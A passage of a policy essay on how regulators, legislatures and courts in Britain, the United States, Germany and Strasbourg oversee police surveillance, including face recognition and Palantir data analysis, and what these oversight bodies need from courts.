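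Britain's Information Commissioner investigated the Gangs Matrix, a Metropolitan Police database that scored people by how likely they were to be involved in gang violence. In November 2018 the regulator found that the force had broken data protection law, for example by failing to distinguish victims from offenders clearly, and gave it six months to fix this. The order led to changes and helped everyone on the list. A later lawsuit got a plainer admission from the force, which accepted in a 2022 settlement that it had been operating the database unlawfully.

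These authorities have an important gap because European data protection law does not cover national security. The United States has no such regulator for its own agencies. In *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, Bloch-Wehba (2026) calls for independent oversight of the Privacy Act, the statute that OPM broke when it opened its files to DOGE staff. Starr (2026) also argues in *Guardrails for Democracy* that Congress should strengthen independent oversight of privacy.

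### Votes before the police buy

More than 20 American cities and counties require police to get approval from elected officials, usually at a public meeting, before they acquire surveillance technology. The requirement applies even if nobody objects, so police cannot avoid the vote by giving one objector what they want. In 2019 San Francisco passed such a law and also banned its departments from using face recognition.

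San Francisco police got around the city's face recognition ban by asking other agencies to run searches for them, at least five times according to a 2024 Washington Post report. In March 2024, voters loosened the approval rule so that police could try a new tool for a year before submitting a policy for it. Anyone who believes in democratic control has to accept the voters' decision, but not the police workaround.

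New Orleans is a worse case. A 2022 ordinance allowed police to use face recognition only to find suspects in particular serious crimes. In May 2025, the Washington Post revealed that for about two years officers had been receiving automatic phone alerts from a private organisation whose cameras compared passing faces with a watchlist. The city had not bought the system, and council members did not know how officers were using it. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared. The council could still ask questions after the pause, but only once someone had told it how police were using the alerts.

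### Complaints against the statute itself in Germany

In Germany, a person can ask the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down a statute before anyone has applied it to them. They must normally file the complaint within a year of the law taking effect and show that the law affects them directly. Because people cannot prove this when police act in secret, the court accepts a reasonable likelihood that they are affected. Under this test, Amnesty and the other plaintiffs in *Clapper* would probably have got a ruling on the merits.

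Journalists, lawyers and activists used this route, with help from the German legal charity Society for Civil Rights, to challenge laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to merge and analyse their databases automatically. Police in Hesse had been doing so since 2017 with software from the American company Palantir and ran thousands of analyses a year, while police in Hamburg had not started using the power.

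On 16 February 2023 the court held both laws unconstitutional. It reasoned that even if police hold each piece of information lawfully, combining the pieces can reveal things that no single piece does, and this is a fresh intrusion on the person. How good a reason police need depends on how much the analysis can reveal. If a law allows almost any data and any method, including self-learning software, police may use the analysis only against a specific danger to something as important as someone's life. If the legislature restricts the data and the methods, a weaker reason may be enough. The two laws restricted very little, yet allowed analysis on weak grounds.

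The court struck down Hamburg's law with immediate effect. It let Hesse keep using its own under tighter conditions until the end of September 2023 at the latest, and Hesse passed a new version that summer.

Neither state could have ended the case by removing the complainants from a database, because the complaint challenged the law itself. A legislature could repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public and for everyone. The court can also sometimes rule after complainants withdraw. In 1998 parents withdrew their complaint against a reform of German spelling shortly before the judgment, and the court ruled anyway because the question mattered to the public.

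This is still a lawsuit, though it can be brought before anyone is harmed, and it was slow. The Hesse complaint dated from 2019, so police used the software under an unconstitutional law for more than three years while the judges considered it. Even after the ruling, the same charity had to file another complaint, in July 2025, against Bavaria's law, under which police also use Palantir's software. But Bavaria has to defend its law against a detailed judgment that binds every German state, and DHS has faced no such judgment over section 1509.

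### The European Court of Human Rights

People in the 46 countries of the Council of Europe can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg once they have tried their own courts. One of the court's rules that matters for withdrawals comes from *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). The judges held that someone can challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that the authorities used it against them, if the law could affect them and their own country offers no effective way to complain.

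Under the other rule, the judges may close a case when the dispute is resolved, but the Convention requires them to continue if respect for human rights demands it. A government can try to end a case against the applicant's wishes by offering money and expressing regret, and the judges decide whether that is enough. In 2003 they rejected such an offer from Turkey in a case about a man who had disappeared, because Turkey had not accepted responsibility or promised to investigate. An applicant who has already received some redress in their own country can usually continue too, unless the government has both admitted the violation and made up for it.

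American judges ask what the agency will do next, while Strasbourg judges care more about whether the government has acknowledged what it did. Fikre, who was removed from a list without explanation, would have had a much easier time in Strasbourg.

The European Court of Human Rights has already ruled on face recognition. Police in Moscow arrested Nikolay Glukhin in 2019, days after he travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. He said that they had traced him with face recognition. The Russian government neither confirmed nor denied it, but police had found him so quickly that the judges inferred they had used it. In July 2023 the court held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Such an inference is a sensible response to a government that withholds information, but few American judges could draw one once the government had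 claimed state secrets.

Glukhin probably gained little from the ruling, because Russia had left the Convention by then and was ignoring the court's judgments. Governments still in the Convention usually pay what they owe, but they can take years to change a surveillance law.

### What these bodies need from courts

Defenders of judicial review reply that most of these bodies can only recommend. The privacy board was right about the phone records and the inspector general was right about the customs summonses, but in both cases officials continued the practice or later resumed it. A judge who had ruled against them could have held them in contempt for doing so.

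Oversight bodies also need courts to protect them. When the president fired LeBlanc and Felten, they could only sue, and the inspectors sued too. In 2012 Hungary cut short its data protection commissioner's term by abolishing the office and setting up another, which the European Union's highest court held illegal two years later. Judges found for the officials in all of these cases, but none has returned to the job. So courts are not very good at protecting these officials either, at least when the government would rather lose the case than reinstate them.

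Supporters of these bodies can answer that judges need them too. Doe's lawyers, for example, could cite the 2017 inspector's report. Defendants who want to challenge searches under section 702 know about the FBI's mistakes mainly because the surveillance court and the privacy board described them.

In the United States, *Slaughter* has made it harder to design better oversight. If Congress gave a privacy regulator the power to make rules for companies or fine them, the president could fire its members. If Congress gave it no power over private parties, it might be able to protect the members from being fired, but they would have less to do. The justices did not discuss a body between these two, with power only over other federal agencies, such as one that could order ICE to delete data. A government lawyer would surely argue that giving such orders is executive power.

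The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the options Congress still has. One is to require a minimum number of members before a commission may act, which would let senators restrain an agency by refusing to confirm nominees. That makes sense for a commission that regulates companies, but it weakens a watchdog, as the privacy board found when three emails stopped it from opening new business. Congress would do better to write the board's 2024 policy into law and let the staff open inquiries and publish their findings even when every seat is empty.
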